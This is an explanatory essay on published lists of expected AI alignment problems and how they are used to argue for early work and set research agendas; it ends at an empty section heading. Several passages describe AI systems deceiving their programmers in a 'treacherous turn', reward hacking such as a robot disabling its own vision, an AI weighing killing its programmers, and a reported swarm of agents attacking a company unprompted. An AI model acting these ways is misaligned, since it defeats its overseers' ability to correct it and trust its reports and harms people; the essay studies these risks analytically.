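# What Lists of Expected AI Alignment Problems Are Used For

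## What lists of expected alignment problems are

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, including when the system is highly capable. Definitions vary in wording. For example, Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls a system aligned if its behaviour fits the values of some chosen party, which could be one person, an organisation or all of humanity. The problem remains open, and researchers have been writing down what they expect to go wrong for more than a decade. A difficulty list is a published list of problems that its authors expect to arise in aligning AI systems, and each entry on it is called an item.

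The word "difficulty" can cover problems that are easy to solve. *Alignment difficulty*, a page on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for researchers in the field), distinguishes several grades of difficulty. The mildest is a problem with a straightforward solution that somebody must still carry out. The next is a problem that is easy for a team that has foreseen it, but whose early forms can be fixed without a general solution, so the early fix may fail later. Problems of this second kind are much of the reason for writing lists.

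### Problems that stay hidden

Engineers typically find a design's faults by testing it. The usual reason given for treating AI differently is that some faults, called context change problems, stay hidden while a system is weak and appear once it passes some level of capability.

Suppose programmers train an AI to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can only make people smile by doing its assigned work well, so the training looks like a success. A more capable version with the same goal could give people heroin or, more fancifully, fill every reachable galaxy with molecular smiley faces. The example comes from *Context disaster*, a page on the now defunct reference site Arbital, which describes it as "extremely oversimplified". It has some basis in fact, since a journal once published a proposal to convey an AI's goal by showing it pictures of smiling faces.

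The same page has a semi-formal version. Let V measure how good an outcome truly is for humans, with 0 as the value of never running the AI at all, and let U be the quantity that the AI maximises. Early on the AI chooses from a narrow set of policies; call the one that scores highest on U π₁. Later it chooses from a wider set, where the top scorer is π₂. Writing E for the expected value, the simplest context change problem is then

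E[V | π₁] > 0, but E[V | π₂] < 0.

In words, the AI's preferred policy is good for people when it has few options but becomes bad for them when it has many. There is reason to expect this if U only approximates V, because the option with the highest U tends to be one where U overstates V, and a wider set of options leaves room for a larger overstatement.

Arbital treats deliberate deception as a separate case, the "treacherous turn", in which the programmers expect π₁ to turn out well for people but the AI already expects that it will not. In a longer version of the smile story, the programmers edited the AI's goals after it tickled people, so it has learned to wait until nobody can edit them again before giving people heroin. A remaining class, "revving into the red", covers systems where intense optimisation makes some component behave strangely for neither of these reasons.

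A sample from one population guarantees nothing about a different population, although it can still be informative if the two are similar. Likewise, good behavior in a weak AI system does not guarantee good behavior once the system becomes strong, but this does not prove that the strong system will behave badly. How similar weak and strong systems are is a difficult empirical question. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), the founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worried in a comment on Arbital that people who disagree about it might find no way to test their disagreement before the "mission-critical stage".

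### Three lists

Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* discusses such lists rather than giving one. It briefly defends trying to foresee difficulties, arguing that people who don't see context change problems in advance won't see them at all. The page is an unfinished draft, with a note to "pick 3 cases" in place of examples.

The page is undated, but the best guess is that it was created in 2015 or early 2016. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, which introduces a later selection of Arbital's pages, says most of them were written around 2015 to 2017, and *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* says the project ended in 2017. The page's identifier on Arbital, 6r, is shorter than 2nm, the identifier of a comment by Yudkowsky dated 16 March 2016, so the page is older than the comment if Arbital issued identifiers in order.

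In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al.) set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. The six writers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, proposed experiments for each problem. They expected problems that researchers could already study to matter more as systems became more autonomous, a reason for looking ahead that does not depend on context change. They also thought that talk of superintelligent machines tended to make discussion less precise.

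Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022) explains in 43 numbered items why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level) to kill everyone if development continues on its present course. He argues that people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that they will have neither.

Laboratories, funders and governments now publish lists too. A research group may even publicize the obstacles to its own work. For example, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has recommended a series of posts in which David Matolcsi, a former staff member, examines several obstacles to its research agenda.

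### The parts of a list

A long list can be poor in both independence and coverage, so counting its items can mislead. Independence is the degree to which items are separate problems rather than restatements or results of one underlying problem. Coverage is the share of the real difficulties that a list contains. *AGI Ruin* has 43 items and *Concrete Problems* has five, but Yudkowsky presents item 17 of *AGI Ruin* as a more general form of item 16, and most of its last seven items are about the people and institutions working on alignment and add no new technical problem.

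A list's selection rule is the test, stated or unstated, that its authors use to decide what goes on it. Amodei and colleagues say they wanted problems "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems. That rule favours tractability, which is how much progress a given amount of extra work on a problem can be expected to bring. Soares and Fallenstein discuss their choice of problems in a section of MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, headed "Why These Problems?". Yudkowsky's rule in *AGI Ruin* is to list true statements that contradict false beliefs about why humanity would survive AGI, so the contents depend partly on which mistakes he had been hearing, and he would have less reason to include a difficulty that everybody already recognised.

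The order of items in a list sometimes reflects an argument and sometimes means almost nothing. *Concrete Problems* orders its problems by where a design goes wrong: first the designer specifies the wrong objective, then has the right objective but cannot practically check it often, then has the right objective but a system that behaves badly because of how it learns. Yudkowsky groups his items under headings but calls the result a "poorly organized list of individual rants". Arbital's pages had no reading order until the staff of LessWrong, the forum that took them over, picked out about twenty and arranged them based on their own taste and the reactions of paid test readers, so the original writers did not choose the emphasis of that sequence.

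The level of detail varies even within one list. Item 8 of *AGI Ruin* is a single sentence, while other items run to long paragraphs. In *Distinguish which advanced-agent properties lead to the foreseeable difficulty*, last edited in June 2016, Yudkowsky proposed that anyone who names a difficulty should at least name the kind of advanced ability that is supposed to produce it. Lists did not always meet that standard. A reader's comment on Arbital's methodology page complains that nobody had described a level of capability at which our poor understanding of self-referential reasoning (a system's reasoning about itself) would lead to catastrophe. The commenter adds that such a description would support the claim that the problem matters and help settle exactly what the problem is.

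How much an author can leave out depends on the intended reader. Amodei and colleagues write for machine learning researchers and frame everything in that field's terms. Yudkowsky writes for people who already accept two ideas. Much of the later argument about lists depends on these ideas, so they need a brief explanation.

- Orthogonality is the thesis, due to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He meant it to counter the assumption that a more intelligent system would naturally come to have better or more humane goals.
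- Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. Burden traces it to Steve Omohundro's account of the "drives" of goal-seeking AI systems, which Bostrom then developed.

Finally, a list's date matters because its forecasts are based on the AI systems and objections of its time, and both change. Yudkowsky remarks in item 2 that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that people ask this less often since AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that makes such predictions.

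### What a difficulty list is not

A catalogue of observed failures records what systems have already done, so it needs evidence, whereas a difficulty list needs an argument that a problem will occur or get worse. The distinction is clear enough for reward hacking as it stood in 2016. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used to train or test a system while defeating the purpose of that measure. Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional cleaning robot that is rewarded for finding no mess and switches off its own vision. Distributional shift, which occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those of its training, is a harder case because researchers had already produced a sizeable literature on it by 2016. It still belongs on a difficulty list because the problem is forecast to become more serious as agents act in broader environments with less supervision. The same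 phenomenon can therefore appear in both kinds of document, depending on whether the writer is reporting that it has happened or predicting that it will happen or get worse.

Risk taxonomies sort harms into kinds, and a good one has a place for every harm. A difficulty list names obstacles to a particular task, and its author may leave out whole regions. *Context disaster* divides context change problems into three classes that look like a taxonomy, including one that the page describes as "everything-else". They are a difficulty list, though, because all three explain why good behaviour in a weak system might fail to carry over to a strong one. The "everything-else" class leaves nothing out, which would be useful in a taxonomy but makes it the weakest item here because it gives a researcher very little to work on.

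A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different teams can compare results. *Concrete Problems* is close to a benchmark because it suggests experiments for every problem, but for some problems nobody yet knew what to measure. For example, a designer could discourage a robot from knocking over a vase in its path by penalising any change to the environment, such as by the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the current state sᵢ and the initial state s₀. But the robot would then also resist changes that have nothing to do with it, including those made by other people. Whether a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing would depend on how the programmer represented it. Until someone settles such questions, there is no score to report for that problem.

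### Purpose, use and effect

A list's purpose is what its authors say it is for, its use is what readers do with it, and its effect is what changes as a result. People can easily confuse these, for instance by treating a list's popularity as proof that it worked.

*AGI Ruin* shows how far a list's use can differ from its stated purpose. Its stated purpose is to contradict false grounds for optimism, not to train researchers, and in item 41 Yudkowsky denies that reading it could turn anyone into a core alignment researcher. Yet the posts that link to it include a newcomer's guide to technical AI safety, from November 2022, and two versions of a strategy curriculum from MATS, a training programme for people entering the field, from March and October 2024. Members of DeepMind's alignment team used it differently, publishing their own opinions of its arguments in August 2022.

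The list's effect is much harder to establish. A link does not show that a course assigns the text, let alone that a student learned from it. The many replies are good evidence of attention, but establishing an effect would require knowing what readers would have believed or worked on without the list.

People use lists of expected alignment problems mainly to argue that alignment work should start early, to set research agendas, to teach newcomers, to provide a shared vocabulary, and to try to persuade people outside the field. They also use the lists to check proposed solutions. Yudkowsky, for example, asks of any alignment scheme how it would apply to a system powerful enough to shut down all the GPUs (the chips that run most AI) in the world.

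## Arguing that work should start early

People often use difficulty lists to argue that alignment work should start before the systems that need it exist. The argument has five premises:

1. Some serious problems appear only in systems more capable than today's. Otherwise engineers could find them all by testing.
2. Meeting these problems unprepared would be very costly or irreversible. Otherwise developers could learn from their mistakes.
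3. People can foresee some of the problems now.
4. Solving them takes years, and nobody can compress those years by hiring more people at the end.
5. Work done now will still apply to the later systems.

### What a list contributes

Lists support premises 1 and 3 the most. A well-argued item describes a problem and explains why weak systems would not show it. If the item is right, it is also an example of a problem that somebody foresaw. Premise 2 is about the stakes, which a list of technical problems can leave out, although *AGI Ruin* covers them in item 3. Yudkowsky accepts there that developers can learn a lot from systems too weak to be dangerous, but argues that nobody would survive to learn from an alignment failure in a system capable enough to kill everyone.

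Premise 4, that solutions take years, also has some support. Yudkowsky compares alignment to the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used sigmoids, a complicated kind of function that worked badly in networks with many layers. Researchers took that long to discover ReLU, which works much better even though it is just max(x, 0). He thinks alignment is similar, and guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

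A long list doesn't show that the work will take long, though, because separate teams can work on separate items at the same time. The time needed depends on how many steps have to follow one another, which Toby Ord calls serial depth in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He compares it to building a skyscraper, where each storey can be built only after the one below. Of the factors he discussed, he was least certain about this one, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

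Some of the years may also go toward work that nobody can do in advance. Rohin Shah, the head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that his team has plenty of ideas and mostly struggles to implement them. Any change to Gemini, the company's main AI model, can violate one of perhaps a hundred other requirements. A team can't fit its ideas to a model that doesn't exist yet.

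A list gives little evidence for premise 5. An item can describe an obstacle correctly even if every early solution to it turns out to be useless. Shah gave an example of how quickly opinion can change. Two or three years before the interview, people liked the idea of adding alignment research to training data so that models could help with such research later. The more common opinion now is that developers should filter it out, because it might teach a model to act like a malicious AI or tell it which safeguards to expect. Shah was arguing against binding commitments by companies, but the example raises the same difficulty for anyone who wants to solve a problem ten years early.

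Very general items may have a better chance of surviving a change of technology. They are also harder to start work on.

### Arbital's case for foresight

Arbital's page on foreseeable difficulties argues mainly for premises 1 and 3. It adds that when a context change problem involves no deliberate deception, even perfect transparency (the ability to read an AI's thoughts) would not reveal it in the early system, because there would be nothing there to find.

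It also argues that if even one of the treacherous turns people have described is real, somebody has to foresee it. This is a good argument for trying to foresee problems in general, but a weaker one for working on any particular problem, because someone who believes that one forecast in ten is right still doesn't know which one.

The section for arguments against the method is nearly empty. It lists none from the literature, only guesses that critics would call the method too pessimistic, or say that it is ungrounded and produces only bad ideas. The main reply is that people are too optimistic about alignment and have expressed that optimism on the record. A note after the reply calls for three prestigious examples, but nobody added them.

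Arbital then proposes building academic respect and consensus around the most obvious difficulties, so that people who claimed alignment would be easy would have to explain why the consensus was wrong or lose respect. A list could help shift the burden of proof in this way. That would be useful if the consensus were correct, but it would be just as effective at silencing people who were right to be optimistic. It is also unclear how a consensus would form about problems that no experiment has shown, since many optimists dispute those problems.

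Shah, a relative optimist, does explain himself. In response to the worry that training will accidentally produce deceptive AIs with long-term ambitions, he says that developers train models by trial and error on tasks lasting a week at most, so the natural prediction is that the models learn to seek short-term rewards. There is no evidence that a difficulty list prompted this answer, but it is the kind Arbital wanted optimists to give.

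### How many problems might come late

In item 13 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky tries to estimate how many problems will stay hidden. He considers an AI that changes its outward behaviour to look more aligned and deceive its programmers. If we know nothing else, he argues, we might guess that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after this one.

The inference is valid as an average, but the share of problems that come after deception could be anything from none to all of them. If nobody knows where deception falls in the order, every position is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that less than a fifth of the problems come later and the same chance that more than four fifths do.

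We also know a little about the order in which problems are likely to appear. To deceive its programmers, an AI needs some idea of what they are looking for. Simpler failures, such as many kinds of reward hacking, don't require this, so deception might appear later than the median problem, with fewer than half the problems still to come. But crude deception might appear long before the kind that fools an expert, so the share of problems remaining depends on which kind we count. It also depends on how finely we divide the problems, and the items on lists are often not independent.

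Another gap is that a problem can first appear after systems start to deceive people but before they become dangerous. If a harmless system starts to deceive people, its developers may still have several generations of harmless systems in which to discover other problems. Learning from those systems would be harder, because developers can't rely on the visible behaviour of a system that might be deceiving them (item 31).

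The case for starting early requires only one serious problem that first appears when failure is fatal, so it doesn't depend on the figure of one half. Item 14 gives a possible example. An AI can seriously consider killing and replacing its programmers only once it expects to succeed. Developers could stage something similar in a toy setting, but Yudkowsky expects that training against the behaviour there would produce fixes that fail in a superintelligence.

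In item 15, he adds that many problems may arrive at about the same time, after a sharp gain in capability. His evidence is human evolution. He argues that human behaviour kept serving reproduction long after farming began, until a fast burst of technology, including contraception, broke many of the links between the two at once. He admits that this is a single data point.

Yudkowsky considers producing the late problems early so that researchers can study them. This helps to the extent that developers forecast all of the problems, produce them in weak systems, and find solutions that still work in powerful ones. A list with good coverage would help with the forecasting, but it would help little with the last requirement, which is premise 5 again.

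### Crossing the bridge later

A common reply to a difficulty list is "we'll cross that bridge when we come to it". As a reader pointed out in a comment on the Arbital page, people usually say this about particular problems, not about foresight in general. Somebody can consistently agree that deception needs attention now and want to leave self-referential reasoning for later.

The standard argument for starting early is that some problems are disastrous the first time they arise. Ord gives another in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He argues that people can't wait until they know when transformative AI will arrive, because the uncertainty will probably last until it is upon us, when it will be too late for anything except knee-jerk responses. He uses "transformative AI" to mean, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific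 progress.

Shah makes a more careful version of the objection. He favours looking at what is going wrong now, forecasting what will go wrong in the next few models over perhaps a year, and then doing fairly normal machine learning research on those problems. He thinks this can work because capabilities have risen smoothly, so researchers should notice problems before they become critical. He concedes that a model's tendency to behave badly can change a lot from one version to the next, even if its abilities don't, and that some risk remains when AIs first become powerful enough to take over.

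People who agree on every item of a list can therefore still disagree about when to start, partly because they expect different amounts of warning or think the work will take different amounts of time. A year's warning is plenty for a problem that takes six months to solve, but of little use for one that takes eight years.

### Work that comes too early

The objection that early work is wasted when the technology changes has been treated most carefully, though the best-known discussion of it is about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) in general. Ord argued in 2014 that we see less clearly the further ahead we look. Suppose someone spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI. It might turn out that AI was not the most important risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. At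 the time, the median expert in a survey of 174 gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Because that was so far off, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later.

But he still thought some work should start early. Changing course and acquiring skills are more valuable the sooner they happen, and an hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He thought some early technical research was useful for these purposes, for instance to find out whether a risk was credible or to attract academics. By the same reasoning, it could make sense to publish a list of difficulties long before anybody should spend a career on them, because a list takes little effort to write and can help people choose a direction.

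In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied that Ord had left out uncertainty about when the risks would arrive. If AI comes soon, only the people working on its safety now can help, so each of them makes more difference than if it comes late and many others have time to contribute.

His first model compares a unit of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (S) with a unit aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away (L). For each case, p is its probability, n is how relevant present work would be, and r is the total amount of work that people will have done before they need a solution. He assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of r, which makes an extra unit of work worth about 1/r. The ratio of the two values v is then

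v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from a few researchers at his institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable, even though early AI seemed much less likely.

Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work done today causes more work later, and that this growth continues until people need the solution. He replaced the last two terms with the ratio of work already done on the two problems, which had a median of 3. The result was 0.66, making work aimed at later AI about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to be somewhere between the models.

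The inputs were very uncertain. In the first model, using the lowest estimate for every term gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. The models support his modest conclusion that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, but not much more. They also only compare which scenario to work on, so they don't show how often early solutions still work after the technology changes.

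Ord's more recent views are closer to Cotton-Barratt's. In *Broad Timelines* he gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. In August 2026 he told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He now thinks direct work on AI safety is more valuable while few people are doing it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also uses a formal model to argue that funders should probably be spending more now.

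He also discounts slow projects by the chance that transformative AI arrives before they have an impact. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving first, so a new book keeps about 80% of its value. The same calculation works for research on a difficulty, but one must also ask whether the research will still apply. *Broad Timelines* points out that nine years earlier there were no large language models. *Concrete Problems* and the Arbital page are older than that, so anyone who began work on their items right away did not know what kind of system would matter.

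### Foresight without experiment

Some critics would go further and say that people can't learn much about a problem until they have a system that shows it. Dario Amodei, who is chief executive of Anthropic and is listed first on *Concrete Problems*, comes close to this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Discussing earlier calls to slow AI down, he says that stopping to study the alignment of 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He calls current models, by contrast, "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

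This is a serious problem for premise 5. If the models of 2023 were like bacteria, the systems available in 2016 for the experiments in *Concrete Problems* were presumably simpler still. Amodei was talking about the value of a pause, not of all early research, but his comparison applies to experiments generally.

The reply is premise 1, that experiments on weak systems can't find a problem that weak systems don't have. But foresight isn't therefore reliable, since a forecaster whose predictions are never tested can stay wrong indefinitely. The Arbital reader's complaint that nobody had explicitly modelled many of the predicted problems suggests that this was a real danger. The most promising compromise is to deliberately produce a predicted problem in a weak system, because researchers can use the forecast to decide what to build, and the experiment can show that the forecast was wrong.

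### How strong the case has to be

A list can support the case for early work without showing that disaster is likely. Shah thinks there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically bad goals by default, but he thinks many arguments are suggestive enough to make this plausible. In his view, that plausibility alone justifies significant effort, and it is why he works on alignment.

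This is ordinary reasoning about risk, like buying fire insurance without expecting a fire. It makes premises 1 to 3 much easier to defend, because each item on a list only has to describe a plausible problem with high stakes. But many problems are plausible, and a list of them gives little guidance about which to work on first.

Shah's position also justifies working on alignment, but it doesn't show that all of the work should start early. For example, he believes researchers can mostly wait to prepare for the use of AI in alignment research, because nobody knows what that use will look like. Somebody who agrees with him about the risk still needs premises 4 and 5 to justify starting on a particular problem today.

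### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that a problem takes 8 years to solve and that dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years. Researchers who start now have a 60% chance of finishing before the systems arrive. Researchers who start in 5 years will finish 13 years from now, which reduces their chance to 35%. Starting now therefore raises the chance of finishing in time by 25 percentage points.

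The gain only matters if the problem is real and the early work still applies. Give these probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. Then

25 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 5 percentage points.

Five points is much less than 25, but it could still justify a lot of work if the alternative is a catastrophe.

An early start matters only if the systems arrive after the early project would finish and before the late one would. Here that window is 5 years out of 20. It would still be 5 years if the problem took 2 years to solve, so in this model a list that makes a problem look harder doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for starting now. If the problem is hard enough, the case gets weaker, because even the early project would often finish too late.

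| Dangerous systems arrive | Years to solve the problem | Success if work starts now | Success if work starts in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 years from now | 2 | 90% | 65% |
| 0 to 20 years from now | 8 | 60% | 35% |
| 0 to 20 years from now | 16 | 20% | 0% |
| 0 to 6 years from now | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 to 6 years from now | 5 | 17% | 0% |
| 2 to 8 years from now | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 to 8 years from now | 5 | 50% | 0% |

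The calculation also assumes that later work is no more likely to apply than earlier work, which Ord's nearsightedness argument gives us reason to doubt. With the original 8-year problem, starting now solves a real problem in time with probability 0.60 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%. If waiting 5 years raised the chance that the work applies from 0.4 to 0.8, starting late would succeed with probability 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 14%, and waiting would be slightly better. A field that can start now and change direction later faces a less stark choice than a researcher with one career might.

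### When there is too little time

Now suppose that dangerous systems will arrive within 6 years. An 8-year project would finish too late even if it started today, so the list is no longer a reason to start it early. The same items are instead reasons to slow AI down or find faster methods, perhaps by having AI systems do some of the alignment research.

The last four rows of the table show why people might want both. A two-year slowdown by itself achieves nothing here, because the work still takes 8 years. Cutting the work to 5 years gives a 17% chance of success, and adding the two-year slowdown raises the chance to 50%.

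AI timelines have shortened. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant roughly 10 to 20 years, and that people with such timelines concluded they should start preparing. Many people on the sceptical side now expect 10 or 20 years.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). According to the letter, society "may need the option to buy time", partly to address emerging risks (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026). The signatories believe that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately, and they want the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026).

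The letter is another argument for starting early, but on ways to slow down rather than on alignment itself. Countries can't agree to slow down in an emergency if nobody has worked out how to check that the others are complying. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the letter doesn't ask anyone to stop or pause.

Amodei's essay followed in September and did call for a slower pace. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He was extrapolating from recent events, so his case relies much less on premise 3 than Arbital's did.

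Amodei also asked the question that anyone arguing for a slowdown has to answer: "what would you do with the extra time?" He answered that researchers would study current models, and he believed that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, premise 5 is easiest to defend shortly before the dangerous systems arrive, when researchers can experiment on similar ones.

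How much time a slowdown needs to provide depends on premise 4. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that many years are necessary because he doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Yudkowsky argued in item 4 of *AGI Ruin* that even if every powerful actor held back, they would only delay the deadline unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

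The measures under discussion would gain less time than either of them wants. Amodei has proposed making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates, from modelling he describes as highly uncertain, that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

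## Setting research agendas

People who accept that alignment work should start early still have to decide what to work on. An agenda-setting list is a difficulty list used to make that decision. Its items have to be unsolved, possible to work on with current means, and specific enough to make progress recognisable. "Align a superintelligence on the first try" is unsolved, but nobody can run that experiment today. "Make AI beneficial" is so vague that two teams could both claim progress while doing opposite things.

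The choice of which alignment problems to study matters because, according to Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, there are far more exciting directions in alignment than people to pursue them. A list can influence this choice directly, when a student or research group picks an item from it, or through funders, who write calls for proposals around lists and so change what researchers can afford to do. A list can also include experiments and test environments, so that readers don't have to invent a test before they start.

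### The five concrete problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is the best-known list written for this purpose. The fictional cleaning robot illustrates all five of its problems.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Experiment suggested in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way | Give an agent a simple goal, such as moving a block, in a toy world where the obstacles change every time, and see whether it avoids them without instructions |
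| Reward hacking | Cover a mess with something it can't see through, or hide from people who might report new messes | Build worlds in which an agent can distort its own perception, and see whether it still pursues the real goal |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper, because it can only occasionally ask whether anybody has lost something | Train an agent to play Atari games while it sees its true reward only rarely |
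| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Build a set of toy worlds with varied dangers that a clever agent could predict |
| Distributional shift | Wash the office pets with soap, having never met a pet before | Train a speech recogniser that knows when it is uncertain about noisy or accented speech |

Scalable oversight shows how a worry can become a research problem. A person might need hours to judge a cleaning robot's work properly, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues propose studying this with an agent that sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but is scored on all of them. A simple baseline ignores every attempt where the reward is hidden, which makes learning very slow. The ideal agent would learn almost as fast as one that always sees its reward. Researchers can measure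 progress by how much of the gap between the baseline and this ideal a new method closes.

Side effects were harder to measure. One suggestion was to penalise an agent's "empowerment", a measure from information theory of how precisely its actions control its future surroundings. But an agent whose only choice is whether to press a button has at most one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts the power to a million homes. The penalty could also encourage the agent to smash a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later. Amodei and colleagues report these faults themselves, which might save readers months of work finding them.

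"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also argues that its problems call for research, and not just for each designer to choose a better objective, because the mistakes have general causes. For example, a robot's success at cleaning may normally rise with the amount of bleach it uses, but if designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The same thing can happen with any measure that tracks success only until somebody optimises it. Knocking over furniture is also bad in almost every task, so a method that prevents it in one task might carry over to others.

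Amodei and colleagues left out scenarios involving superintelligence, which they thought unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents. They required problems to be "ready for experimentation today", which made the list easy to use but tied its contents to the technology of 2016. Deception is not one of the five problems. However serious it was, it wasn't ready for experiments, because nobody then had a system that could attempt the treacherous turn. Ten years later there are public benchmarks for deception, so it would now meet the same requirement.

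### Did the list change what people worked on?

Historians of the field give the list a lot of credit. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that it turned the philosophical concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda, from which work on alignment, control and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) emerged. Their account is good evidence of the list's reputation, but their data can't test whether it had this effect. They studied who wrote papers with whom at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. They deliberately avoided citations, which they considered a noisy sign of influence, and their data begin four years after the list came out.

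Later test environments are better evidence of the list's influence. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small games for testing agents. Some of the games cover side effects, reward gaming, safe exploration and distributional shift, which are four of the five concrete problems under nearly the same names. Amodei and colleagues had also asked for a set of toy environments. The list very likely affected the form of this work, but DeepMind researchers were already studying some of the other problems in the set, such as how to interrupt an agent safely, so they might well have built something similar without it.

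It is also hard to tell whether the list caused the research that followed. Amodei and colleagues based much of their discussion of scalable oversight on an informal essay that one of them had already written, and they would probably have pursued their own problems without publishing a list. They also predicted that the problems would become more pressing as systems became more autonomous. If they were right, increasing autonomy could explain both why the problems were on the list and why people later worked on them.

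Safe exploration and distributional shift already had many papers when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed them in 2016, so further growth in those areas is weak evidence that the list influenced research. Side effects and reward hacking had fewer papers, so growth there would be somewhat stronger evidence. A better test would compare the list's five problems with others that were equally ready for experiments in 2016 but that the list left out. Citation counts can't replace this comparison, because researchers also cite well-known papers to introduce work they had already decided to do. The popularity of the term "reward hacking" can't replace it either, because people can use the term without taking up the research.

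The field has since moved on from the list. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 as AI safety. Of these, 72% are about interpretability (761), red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422), or alignment training (398). Scalable oversight, the only one of the five concrete problems with its own category, has 113. This partly reflects Silva's definitions, which put ordinary robustness research in a separate class and so probably exclude much of the work on distributional shift.

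Silva's figures also suggest that putting a topic on an agenda may not be enough to get it studied. The safety categories come from published research agendas, including one from Anthropic, yet four of the categories have only 28 papers in total: control (keeping a possibly misaligned AI from doing harm), scheming and deception, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the agendas date from 2025, after most of the papers, and because AI companies often publish such research on their own websites, which Silva didn't count.

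### MIRI's agenda

Soares and Fallenstein also used tractability as a criterion in the agenda they wrote for MIRI, but they arrived at very different problems. They looked for topics that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would help with building aligned systems specifically, not just intelligent ones. They excluded anything that researchers could leave to earlier AI systems. The agenda included decision theory, reasoning under uncertainty about mathematical facts, and corrigibility, which is a system's willingness to let people correct it.

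The two agendas overlap. Amodei and colleagues note that MIRI had studied several of their topics, including agents that tamper with their own reward, though at a "more philosophical level" and without much attention to modern machine learning. The agendas differed mainly in what counted as progress. For MIRI, a theorem or a better definition could count, so it could study problems before the systems needed for experiments existed. The risk was that the theory would turn out not to describe the systems people built.

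MIRI also differs in preferring neglected topics. Amodei and colleagues included two problems that already had large literatures, and they reviewed that earlier work at length. Their review helps readers who want to start quickly, though someone looking for work that others won't do might prefer MIRI's approach.

### Lists from laboratories and funders

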